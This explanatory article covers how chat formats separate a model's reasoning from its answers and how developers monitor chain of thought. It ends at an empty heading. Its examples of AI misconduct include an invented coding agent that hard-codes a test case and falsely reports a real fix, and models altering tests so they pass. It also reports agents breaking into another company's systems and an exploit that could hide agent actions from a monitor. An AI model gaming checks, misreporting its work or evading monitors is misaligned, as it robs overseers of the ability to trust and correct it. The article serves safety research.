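# Separate reasoning channels in AI conversation formats and the monitoring of chain of thought

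## What a reasoning channel is and what it means to monitor one

A reasoning channel is the part of a language model's output that a conversation format marks off for working towards an answer. The rest, the answer channel, is the text meant for the user. Many current models write their reasoning in the first channel, then a reply in the second that may mention little of it. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought (CoT). Developers read it, mostly with the help of other models, to catch mistakes and misconduct that the reply leaves out. It is an open question whether a fixed boundary between the two channels helps or harms this monitoring, and the answer depends a good deal on how models came to write a chain of thought.

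### From next tokens to reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Writing a long reply can repeat this step thousands of times. Each token becomes input for every later step, so what the model writes before its answer can change the answer.

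*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, traces the practice of having models reason in writing to "scratchpads", intermediate computations that models wrote out mainly for problems about computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to elicit such reasoning. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two more cans, and the answer works through the sum before giving the total. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B model reached the highest accuracy to date on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and beat a version of GPT-3 that had specialised training and a second model to check its answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the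 same behaviour without any examples.

Reasoning models do this without the instruction because their developers train them to, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the kinds of text that led to high rewards more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the answer or on the result of an action. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended, describes a very pure case, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its developers used no human-written reasoning. They rewarded accuracy, which a program could check by matching answers or running code, and correct format, which meant putting the reasoning inside its markers, but neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

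### Channels, tool calls and monitors

The markers let software separate the chain of thought from the answer, though the method varies by format. A third kind of output is the tool call, a structured request to run a command, edit a file or send a message. Outside software carries out the request and returns the result as text for the model to read. A model that makes a long series of these calls is called an agent.

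A monitor is a person or a model that reads another model's reasoning, actions or answers to detect misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, which reviews an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already run such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

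In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that converts dates and to make sure all the tests pass. The agent writes in the reasoning channel: "Two tests still fail on leap years. Fixing the rule means rewriting most of the function. Both tests only check 29 February 2024, so I can return the expected value for that one date." It then makes a tool call that adds a special case to the code. In the answer channel, it tells the user: "I have repaired the date conversion, and all the tests now pass."

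The tests do pass, so a monitor that reads only the answer finds nothing wrong. A monitor that also reads the tool call sees an odd special case but has to guess its purpose, which the reasoning reveals. Delaney, Guest and Araujo mention a similar, real shortcut in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In experiments, researchers found that models whose task was to make code work instead altered a test so that the existing code would pass.

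### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

The invented case is easy to monitor because the agent wrote in plain English and gave its actual reason, and a monitor of ordinary competence could see what was wrong. These three conditions do not always occur together, and each has its own term.

Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes measuring it with a model that is calibrated against human ratings and scores reasoning from 0 to 4. The score is based on whether a person with the user's command of language could follow the reasoning without outside help. Developers do not yet share a definition of legibility. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, the developers first collected thousands of examples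 of conversational reasoning and then added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward is a mild form of CoT pressure, which is any training signal computed from the reasoning text. An AI monitor may be able to understand reasoning that people cannot, but *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which treats legibility as one aspect of monitorability, leaves open how well.

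Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) welcomes models that "show their working" but cautions, as its title indicates, that the working shown may not match what the model thinks. Suppose the coding agent had internally settled on the special case before it wrote anything, and the remark about rewriting the function was an afterthought. The reasoning would then be an unfaithful account of how the agent reached its decision, but it would still expose the shortcut.

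Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the material it receives. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that states its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to cover actions, outputs and any other available evidence. In both uses, monitorability depends on the monitor and the property it is meant to detect. Researchers have several ways of scoring it.

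In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where reasoning has one of these two properties without the other. In their first study, open-weight models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models, acting as the monitor, judged each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by the smallest model, it matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched them 53% of the time. Across three models, it judged only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses to be incorrect. In one failure, the jury had the model's whole argument but unanimously accepted its false claim that null characters hidden in a string would cause a memory overflow. The claim was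 false because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

To test whether the reasoning was faithful, Li and colleagues suppressed a direction in the smallest model's internal activity that was associated with identifying a vulnerability. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This suggests but does not establish that the reasoning was faithful. The task is also hard for a monitor, because a subtle technical error is harder to spot than a declared intention to cheat.

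In their second study, by contrast, models answered factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to an authority, and a monitor correctly distinguished the answers that changed from those that didn't in a small set of cases. Seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remains unverified, though not refuted. A simple rule that used only the final answer also did just as well as the monitor, which shows that a monitor with access to the reasoning channel may not need it to succeed.

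### Why reasoning in words is an opportunity, and why it may not last

The case for relying on the reasoning channel comes largely from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations. Its argument starts from how reasoning models are trained. When an ordinary model is prompted to produce a chain of thought, that text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes. Under an outcome reward, training shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to a good answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. A monitor that finds such an intention can block the action, replace it with a safer one, or pass the case on for closer review.

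Why would a model write the intention down? Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, and they are of unequal strength.

One reason monitoring can work is that models sometimes have to reason in text. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A result computed near the top can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to another machine unnoticed, probably require long planning of this kind. The architecture does not guarantee that people can read this text, but Korbak and colleagues note that models learn from human text and by default use words in roughly the human way.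 They also concede that a model could write out harmless steps and do the incriminating part elsewhere.

The other reason is propensity. Models often write out reasoning even when they don't need to, and researchers have found phrases as blunt as "Let's hack" in the records. The leap-year shortcut is so simple that a capable model might take it without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that catches it depends on this propensity. Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of the monitoring success to date comes from necessity and how much from propensity, but they expect propensity to be less robust.

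"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes the opportunity as fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. More reinforcement learning might make the reasoning less readable, since training on outcomes alone does not reward readable English. Developers might also train the chain of thought directly, for instance to make it shorter or to keep offensive content out of it. Training that grades only the answer could still alter the reasoning, an effect called spillover, because largely the same weights produce both. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their judgement of the answer, and a reward model trained on those ratings would pass the preference on. New architectures might carry out long reasoning in internal numerical states, using few words or none.

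Even with none of these changes, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without one. The position paper therefore recommends using CoT monitoring alongside other safety work. It also recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Later reports have mostly supported the worry. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two indirect indicators. No-CoT capability is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning, and it rises as base models get better at predicting text and with some architecture changes. CoT controllability is how often a model succeeds in shaping its reasoning text when instructed to, and reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase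 it. OpenAI calls the indicators imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Taylor and colleagues, who test models before release, find that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they expected. The worry about architecture is no longer hypothetical either, since Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI has changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before each token of reasoning.

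### Two hypotheses about the boundary

A model can write out its reasoning and its answer in a single undivided reply, as prompted models did in 2022. Putting the reasoning in a separate channel is a further choice, and there are two opposed views of how it affects monitoring.

According to the shielding hypothesis, the boundary between reasoning and answer protects the reasoning from pressure to look good. Developers can grade only the answer if they know where the reasoning ends. The boundary also lets them polish what the user sees without changing the reasoning, and it shows monitors where to look. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading developers, applies this view in practice. It advises against training chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal, and declines to recommend that developers publish them, since a public readership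 would create pressure to sanitise them. If the hypothesis is right, models whose training grades only the answer should stay candid in the reasoning channel, including about misconduct, and monitors that read the channel should catch more of it.

The split-behaviour hypothesis predicts a worse result from the same training. Across many graded problems, the model's reward depends only on its answer, not on its reasoning. The model might learn that its reasoning goes unchecked and use it to plan things it would never put in an answer. Or it might simply learn separate habits for the two channels, so that good conduct learned in the answer does not carry over to the reasoning, or reasoning that looks fine is followed by a bad action.

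Both hypotheses predict a difference between the channels, so an agent that admits to a shortcut in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer fits either one. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would need to know whether the model stays candid once it has reason to believe that someone reads its reasoning, whether grading only the answer leaves the reasoning unchanged, and whether a model that reasons badly in the unwatched part also goes on to act badly.

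## How conversation formats separate reasoning from answers

The boundary that both hypotheses refer to consists of a few tokens. A chat template turns a conversation into one string for the language model, adding markers to show where each message begins and ends and whose it is. Formats for reasoning models have additional markers for the chain of thought. The model writes most of these itself, and ordinary software then uses them to split the output into reasoning, tool calls and answer. The main designs are think tags, OpenAI's Harmony format and Anthropic's thinking blocks.

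### Think tags in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

A pair of think tags encloses the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write these tags from an instruction and a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* prints the instruction, a short English paragraph describing a conversation in which an assistant first thinks "in the mind" and then answers. It specifies think tags for the reasoning and answer tags for the answer, and shows their order with placeholders. The question comes after the word "User", and the prompt ends with "Assistant:", from which the model continues.

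A model may ignore such an instruction, so the developers rewarded compliance. Each attempt earned the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, with equal weight. The model made 16 attempts at every question, and training compared them with one another through a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

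Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer and use of the tags are worth one point each, all 16 attempts get the answer wrong, and half of them use the tags. Attempts with tags score 1 and the others score 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1 with tags and −1 without, and the model learns the format even from problems it cannot solve. Once every attempt uses the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each score and no longer affects the advantages.

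The developers deliberately limited this reward to structure so they could watch the reasoning develop without steering it. They used a format reward again for general requests in the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning.

The usual template for later models of this type includes the opening think tag. In the version that *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) prints, the prompt ends with a marker for the assistant's turn and the open tag, so the model is already inside the reasoning channel when it generates its first token. The model only needs to close the channel, and software can do that too. To make a model skip its reasoning, researchers add a dummy thought ("Okay, I think I have finished thinking") and the closing tag.

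Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, is trained so that its thinking can be switched off. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers fine-tuned a reasoning model on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. In the examples without thinking, the user's message ends with a "no think" flag, and the response begins with an empty think block, which is an opening and a closing tag with nothing between them. A user can therefore switch thinking off by writing the flag. A developer can instead set the template's enable_thinking option to false, which makes the template write the empty block at the start of the model's turn. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared the strings for the thinking and non-thinking modes and found that they differ only in this block and the blank space after it.

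This small change has a large effect. The biggest Qwen3 model scored 81.5% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, with thinking and 24.7% without. Explicit flags may be a better switch than the empty block. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes another model with both modes, found in early experiments that explicit flags changed the mode more reliably than template cues, and removed the empty block.

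Qwen3 also lets users cap the length of the reasoning. When the model reaches the cap, software stops it, inserts a first-person sentence giving the user's limited time as the reason for answering immediately, and adds the closing tag. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces templates that suggest the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B has something similar. When thinking is off, its template fills the reasoning channel with a statement that the thinking budget is 0 and "I will directly start answering the question". A monitor that assumed the model wrote every sentence in the reasoning channel would be wrong about these.

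### What open-weight models used in 2026

Think tags remained the common convention. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two models trained mainly for coding agents, says the developers adopted the tags to align with open-source practice. The details still vary between models. Laguna's template writes an opening tag when thinking is on and only a closing tag when it is off, while Seed-OSS adds its own prefix to the tags.

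Google's Gemma 4 models use a format closer to named channels. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), which covers a related model, a channel marker and the word "thought" open the reasoning, another channel marker closes it, and the answer follows without a label. A thinking token in the system instruction, the part of the prompt that sets the model's general behaviour, turns the reasoning on. Without that token, the model still writes a thought channel but leaves it empty.

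Reasoning can't be turned off in at least one of the strongest open-weight models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists Kimi K3 as always thinking, with maximum effort as the default, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as thinking by default. The list doesn't include the models' markers, but Laguna's developers adapted a parser written for DeepSeek-V3 and a tool-call format from GLM, another model series, which suggests that at least the earlier models in these families used similar markers.

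### Harmony and its three channels

In the Harmony format, on which OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models, every message from the model is labeled with a channel. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a message begins with a start marker, followed by a header that gives the sender's role and, after a channel marker, the channel. A message marker separates the header from the content, and an end marker closes the message. Two other markers can replace the end marker and stop generation. The return marker shows that the final answer is complete, and the call marker shows that the model is calling a tool. Each marker is a single token with its own number in the model's vocabulary (the start marker is 200006).

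The analysis channel holds the chain of thought, and the final channel holds the answer. The commentary channel is for calls to developer-defined functions, such as a weather lookup. The model may also use it for a preamble that OpenAI intends the user to see, such as a short plan before several calls. Calls to the built-in web browser and Python interpreter normally go to the analysis channel. The analysis channel can therefore contain actions as well as reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the analysis or only the commentary will miss some of what an agent does.

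OpenAI states that it has not trained the chain of thought to the same safety standards as the final output. Because the reasoning may contain harmful content, the company advises developers not to show it to users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* adds that the reasoning could also reveal the developer's instructions, and recommends showing a summary from a second model that blocks harmful content. The statement describes only what OpenAI left out of training and sets no rule for what the channel may contain. Leaving out that training follows from the shielding hypothesis.

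### One exchange in both formats

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model calls a tool. The example ends after the tool's result, so the last two rows of the table are invented. The right-hand column shows the same content in a typical think-tag template.

| Content | Harmony | Think tags |
|---|---|---|
| The question, "What is the weather like in SF?" | Start marker; role "user"; message marker; text; end marker | Marker that opens the user's message; text; marker that closes it |
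| Reasoning: "Need to use function get_current_weather." | Start marker; role "assistant"; channel marker; "analysis"; message marker; text; end marker | Marker that opens the model's message; opening think tag; text; closing think tag |
| Tool call with the location San Francisco | Start marker; role "assistant"; channel marker; "commentary"; name of the function as recipient; a marker for the data type; message marker; location; call marker | In the same message: opening tool-call tag; function name and location; closing tool-call tag; marker that closes the message |
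| Tool result: sunny | Start marker; name of the function as role; "assistant" as recipient; channel marker; "commentary"; message marker; text; end marker | A new message from outside the model, with its own markers |
| Reasoning: "The result is clear, so I can answer." | As for the earlier reasoning, on the analysis channel | A new message from the model: opening think tag; text; closing think tag |
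| Answer: "It is sunny in San Francisco." | Start marker; role "assistant"; channel marker; "final"; message marker; text; return marker | Text with no label of its own; marker that closes the message |

Software writes the start marker and the word "assistant", and the model then begins by writing the channel. If the model writes several messages in a row, it also writes the start marker and role for each later message.

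The formats differ most in the last row. With think tags, the answer is whatever remains after a parser removes the reasoning and tool calls. If the model never writes the closing tag, no answer remains. In Harmony, the answer has its own label, and the corresponding mistake is for the model to mislabel its text.

### Anthropic's thinking blocks

Anthropic documents the format of its API, which developers' software uses to send requests to Claude and receive replies, but not the format of the underlying tokens. A reply is a list of blocks. In the example from Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, a thinking block with a text field and a signature field precedes a text block with the answer. Anthropic notes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 may think before its first tool request and again after reading each result, so thinking blocks and tool calls can alternate in an agent's run.

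Anthropic fills the text field with a summary of the chain of thought, never the raw version, or leaves it empty, which is the default on many models. The signature field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, as AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains. The developer's software stores the encrypted reasoning and sends it back but cannot read it. Anthropic uses the signature to verify that Claude wrote the block. With Claude Fable 5.1, the check also covers the rest of the conversation. If a developer has changed an earlier message, the system prompt or the tools, the API rejects the request by default, according to Anthropic's *preserved thinking*. The developer can choose to have the affected thinking blocks dropped instead.

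This differs from the open formats, in which anyone who runs the model can write a sentence into the reasoning channel and present it as the model's. But signatures do not ensure that a response contains any reasoning. Some Claude models let a developer force a tool call, and Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* explains that the response then skips thinking and starts with the call. In that case, a monitor can see the tool call but has no reasoning before it to read.

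### What the boundary is technically

The network uses the same weights to compute the reasoning, the closing marker and the answer. The reasoning ends when the software picks the closing marker as the next token. A parser, a program that searches the output for markers, then separates the reasoning from the answer by putting them into different fields.

A marker works only through what the model has learned about it, as the Laguna developers found when they added theirs. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The think tags had random embeddings that stayed unchanged throughout the first and longest phase of training. When the larger model, M.1, began to learn from conversations, the mismatch between these embeddings and those of ordinary tokens made training unstable. The developers fixed this by setting each new marker's embedding to the average of the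 embeddings of the ordinary word pieces that spell it. The opening think tag therefore started with roughly the meaning of the word "think", and the model learned the tag's function from examples.

Harmony relies on instruction as well as training. The recommended system message lists the valid channels, states that every message must have one, and directs function calls to the commentary channel. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the format.

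Models can differ in how strongly their internal representations reflect a format marker. Li, Li and colleagues placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message, changing only the template's role markers, and examined the internal representations of 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the representations distinguished the model's own message from the other two. The other 12 showed no such difference by the same criterion. The experiment tested role markers, not channel markers, and did not compare reasoning with answers, but it gives a reason to doubt that every model distinguishes labeled text as sharply as the parser does.

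### When earlier reasoning stays in the context

Reasoning takes up space in the context, the text that the model receives at each step, so many formats remove it once it is no longer needed. For Harmony, OpenAI tells developers to drop all earlier analysis messages after the model has sent a message on the final channel, though function calls on the commentary channel can stay. If the model's last message was a tool call, developers have to include its reasoning since the previous final answer along with the tool's result, because the model calls tools in the middle of its reasoning and needs the earlier part to continue. In the weather exchange, the model receives its thought about which function to use together with the result, and both of its thoughts have been removed by the time it receives the user's next question, about tomorrow.

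Other models differ in how they handle reasoning from earlier turns. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test, found that DeepSeek-R1 requires developers to remove the reasoning before the next request, while Kimi K2 Thinking requires them to keep it. GPT-5 drops its reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps only the summary. DiffusionGemma's developers tell users to leave out earlier thoughts, while Laguna's developers trained their models with all earlier reasoning included in the context.

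The same comparison says Claude Opus 4 carries its full thinking forward through the encrypted signatures. An older version of Anthropic's *extended thinking* says developers must return thinking blocks only when using tools, and can otherwise omit the blocks from earlier turns. Anthropic now describes developers as sending the blocks back with each exchange so that Claude has the full context, though its *Steering thinking* still accepts a history in which some turns have no thinking blocks. For Gemini 3 models, Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* requires developers to return the encrypted signatures from previous responses even at the minimal thinking level.

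A developer cannot safely switch rules for keeping earlier reasoning, because changing what the model keeps also changes the format. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared keeping and dropping earlier reasoning in ScienceWorld, a text environment where an agent carries out science tasks. For gpt-oss, both conditions needed custom renderings of the earlier turns, so the results cannot separate the value of the old reasoning from the effect of the new formatting. In a control with an 8B model, formatting alone moved the median cost ratio from 1.43 to 7.31.

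A monitor can lose a lot of information if the logs follow the same rule as the context. Suppose the user of the coding agent that took the leap-year shortcut accepts the repair and then asks for a time-zone option. If the template drops earlier reasoning, it removes the reasoning about 29 February before the next turn begins. A log copied from the context at the end of the session contains the odd special case and the claim that the conversion works, but not the sentence that explained the special case. That sentence is also missing from the model's context, so if the user asks why the special case is there, the model has to generate a new explanation without access to its original reasoning.

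Saving each output as the model produces it, before any template rewrites the history, preserves an exact record. A history that keeps the reasoning may still differ from the original output. For example, OpenAI tells developers to replace the return marker with an end marker when they store a Harmony answer.

Long agent runs can lose reasoning even without a new message from the user. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a strategy for handling an overflowed context, in which software clears all reasoning older than the last ten assistant turns and a model then summarises the conversation. For OpenAI and Anthropic models, the software also removes the encrypted content and signatures. Neither the summary nor the remaining context then contains the older reasoning in any form.

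### Parsing and placement failures

Many known failures are mismatches between the marker and the parser. Laguna's developers found two in vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models. To check whether the reasoning had ended, one parser searched the entire prompt for a closing think tag. That works if the template removes old reasoning, but Laguna's template keeps it, so the parser could find a tag from an earlier turn and treat new reasoning as the answer. The other fault occurred when vLLM delivered several tokens at once. If a closing tag and the text after it arrived together, the parser silently discarded the text.

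The lost text looked exactly as if the model had misused its markers. A researcher who finds a gap in the reasoning, or reasoning in the answer, therefore has to rule out a software error before drawing any conclusion about the model.

Tags can also be missing for harmless reasons. If the template has already written the opening tag, the model's output contains only the closing one, and a program that looks for a pair won't find one. If the model reaches its length limit while still thinking, the output has no closing tag either. Laguna's developers warn that even a missing newline or a trailing space can seriously degrade a model after deployment. During training, they re-render the history after every step and check that it matches the stored text exactly.

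Harmony's markers sometimes reach the user. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a thread on a forum for users of the agent-building toolkit LangChain, a developer describes an agent that searched a user manual. It handled a few tool calls without trouble, but when a question needed about five or more, it sometimes returned a raw tool call, markers included, as its final answer and stopped. The developer found that the model had put a function call in the analysis channel instead of the commentary channel, and the connecting software could not parse it there. Another user blamed the model, and a third still had the problem after upgrading LangChain. Both explanations may be right, since the model can choose the wrong channel and the parser can lack a rule for handling it. The evidence is anecdotal, and the thread does not include a failure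 rate.

Reasoning can also get lost when it passes between different companies' software. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* notes that hosts of open models have no agreed name for the field that contains the reasoning. Some use "reasoning" and others "reasoning_content", so a monitor that looks for only one name may miss reasoning stored under the other. The same guide warns that prompts in the wrong format can cause cascading errors, or at least make tool calls worse.

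Misplacing think tags can change a model's output as well as confuse a parser. *Lucy* (2025), a paper on a small web-search model, tested this with Qwen3-4B by moving tool calls and their results in and out of think tags. Accuracy was 81.6% with the ordinary prompt and 82.2% with a single think block around all the tool interactions, left open for the model to continue. When the block was closed, accuracy fell to 77.4% and the model tried to call tools. Accuracy was 73.8% with the calls outside the tags and the results inside, and 63.0% with a separate think block after each call. In the last two arrangements, the model returned empty strings. The test covered only one small model and one dataset.

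Reasoning can also appear outside its channel, sometimes by design. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to reason, and uses Qwen3 with thinking switched off throughout training and evaluation. Any worked solution therefore comes after the empty think block, where a parser treats it as the answer. In one condition of *Think or Remember*, the model was asked to write a visible note of at most 40 words before each action. Evidence of unintended cases is weaker. In the LessWrong forum post *did i catch claude cheating*, a user reports that Claude appeared to think outside its thinking blocks, but this is one person's unverified observation.

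Parsers sort text by its markers, not its meaning, so reasoning can end up in a tool call as easily as in an answer. If the coding agent had explained its shortcut in a code comment, the explanation would have been part of the tool call that edited the file. Remarks in a search query or a command's arguments are also part of a tool call. A monitor that read only the reasoning channel would have missed the explanation, and an empty channel would have been weak evidence that the model had not reasoned in writing.

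Misplaced reasoning also matters during training. If the parser puts reasoning in the answer, a reward based on the answer will also put pressure on that reasoning, which the boundary between them is meant to prevent.

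## Who can read the reasoning, and what developers disclose about it

The reasoning channel of a leading commercial model is read, but rarely by the model's users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, OpenAI monitors all internal use of the model with tools, including the chain of thought. Customers get a summary of the reasoning at best. This complicates the split-behaviour hypothesis, in which a model learns to treat its reasoning as unobserved. Even if a monitor reads every word of the reasoning, the model gets no training signal from this when the training reward ignores the reasoning.

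### Raw, summarised, encrypted and withheld reasoning

Raw reasoning is the text exactly as the model generated it. A summary is a second model's account of that text. Encrypted reasoning, as in Claude's signature fields, is complete but unreadable to the customer. Withheld reasoning never leaves the developer's servers.

The raw reasoning of the coding agent that made a special case of 29 February contains the sentence that reveals the shortcut. A summary might keep that sentence or reduce it to "fixing the date conversion", in which case a reader could not tell whether the agent or the summariser had left out the shortcut. An encrypted copy preserves the sentence, but a customer who wants to check the agent's work cannot read it.

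The table shows what each party could read in late 2026.

| Reader | OpenAI's hosted models | Anthropic's Claude | Google's Gemini | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | A filtered summary | At most a summary, if the application shows it | At most a summary, if the application shows it | Whatever the application shows |
| Application developer | A summary and encrypted reasoning | A summary or an empty field, and encrypted reasoning | A summary on some models, and encrypted signatures | Raw text |
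| The company's monitors | Raw text, for all internal use of Astra with tools | Raw text, at least in published tests of monitors | Raw text, at least in published tests of monitors | Raw text, for whoever runs the model |
| Outside evaluators | Raw text for some, on agreed terms | Case by case | Raw text, if proportionate to a specific purpose | Raw text, without asking |

Developers who use an open-weight model on someone else's servers usually get the raw reasoning too. OpenAI asks companies that host gpt-oss to include the reasoning in the reply unless the request excludes it. A newer interface has separate fields for the raw reasoning and for a summary that the application can display. It is then up to the application developer to keep the raw reasoning from users.

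Even summaries can be missing. According to a passage from the Astra card quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, the interface for ordinary users did not provide summaries consistently in AISI's tests, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyber operations. A customer supervising a long-running agent through its summaries could have had nothing to read for most of the run.

The public sees only excerpts that developers choose. OpenAI added examples of Astra's reasoning to the system card a few days after release. In a report on agents that had interfered with its monitoring, the company printed the original reasoning beside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because the original was hard to follow.

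### Monitors and training graders

OpenAI has a strong reason to keep reading the channel, because it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. When the internal monitor finds signs of misconduct by Astra, it alerts people who can stop the run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that a parallel system covers all cases in which outside customers use Astra with tools. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that Astra's launch would include additional monitoring of the chain of thought. OpenAI's software may therefore read reasoning that is hidden from the customers who pay for it.

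This coverage is recent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its CoT monitor, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught them. Investigators could still read the agents' reasoning afterwards. A company can preserve the log without having a monitor read it in time to stop an action, or do the reverse.

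A monitor can also miss part of what it is supposed to cover. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

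Outsiders know least about the training graders, the programs and models that assign rewards. OpenAI said that it did not train gpt-oss's reasoning to the safety standards of the answer, but this does not rule out other rewards based on the reasoning. DeepSeek disclosed that it rewarded reasoning for keeping to a single language. A mistake in the training software can also give a grader access to reasoning that the developer meant to withhold.

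The Astra card describes reasoning as a way for models to follow OpenAI's guidelines and policies. If training rewards answers that comply with a policy, it can also favour reasoning that works through the policy, even if no grader reads that reasoning.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman think that outsiders often cannot verify whether training put pressure on the reasoning, and that developers are unlikely to disclose it because training details are commercially sensitive. The shielding hypothesis depends on training that puts no pressure on the reasoning, and for commercial models outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's word for that.

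### Why developers hide the raw text

Developers fear distillation, in which competitors use the raw reasoning to train their own models. OpenAI also warns of harmful content and leaked instructions in gpt-oss's reasoning, and the Frontier Model Forum worries about pressure to sanitise the reasoning.

These reasons justify different restrictions. The risk of harmful content supports filtering what users see, but the risk of leaked instructions is no reason to hide the text from the developer who wrote those instructions. Distillation is a reason to withhold it from developers too, since a competitor can open a developer account. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it strengthened its protection against unauthorised distillation with the GPT-6.2 models. Pressure to look good would come mainly from a large audience, so it is a weak reason to refuse a few evaluators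 who have agreed to confidentiality. The main remaining risk with them is a leak.

The objections come from people outside the developer who have to judge a model's conduct. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood led an outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Infobae quotes him as saying that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered it. Apollo Research (2026) describes the chain of thought as a primary means of detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A deceptive model that recognizes a test might behave well during it and differently in use. Outside evaluators can look for this awareness in the reasoning only when the developer chooses to share the reasoning with them.

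Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, make a legal and political argument that progress in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of outsiders' ability to scrutinise the systems, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They discuss unmonitorable AI in general, but their argument also applies to readable reasoning that only the company whose conduct is in question can access.

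### What outside evaluators receive

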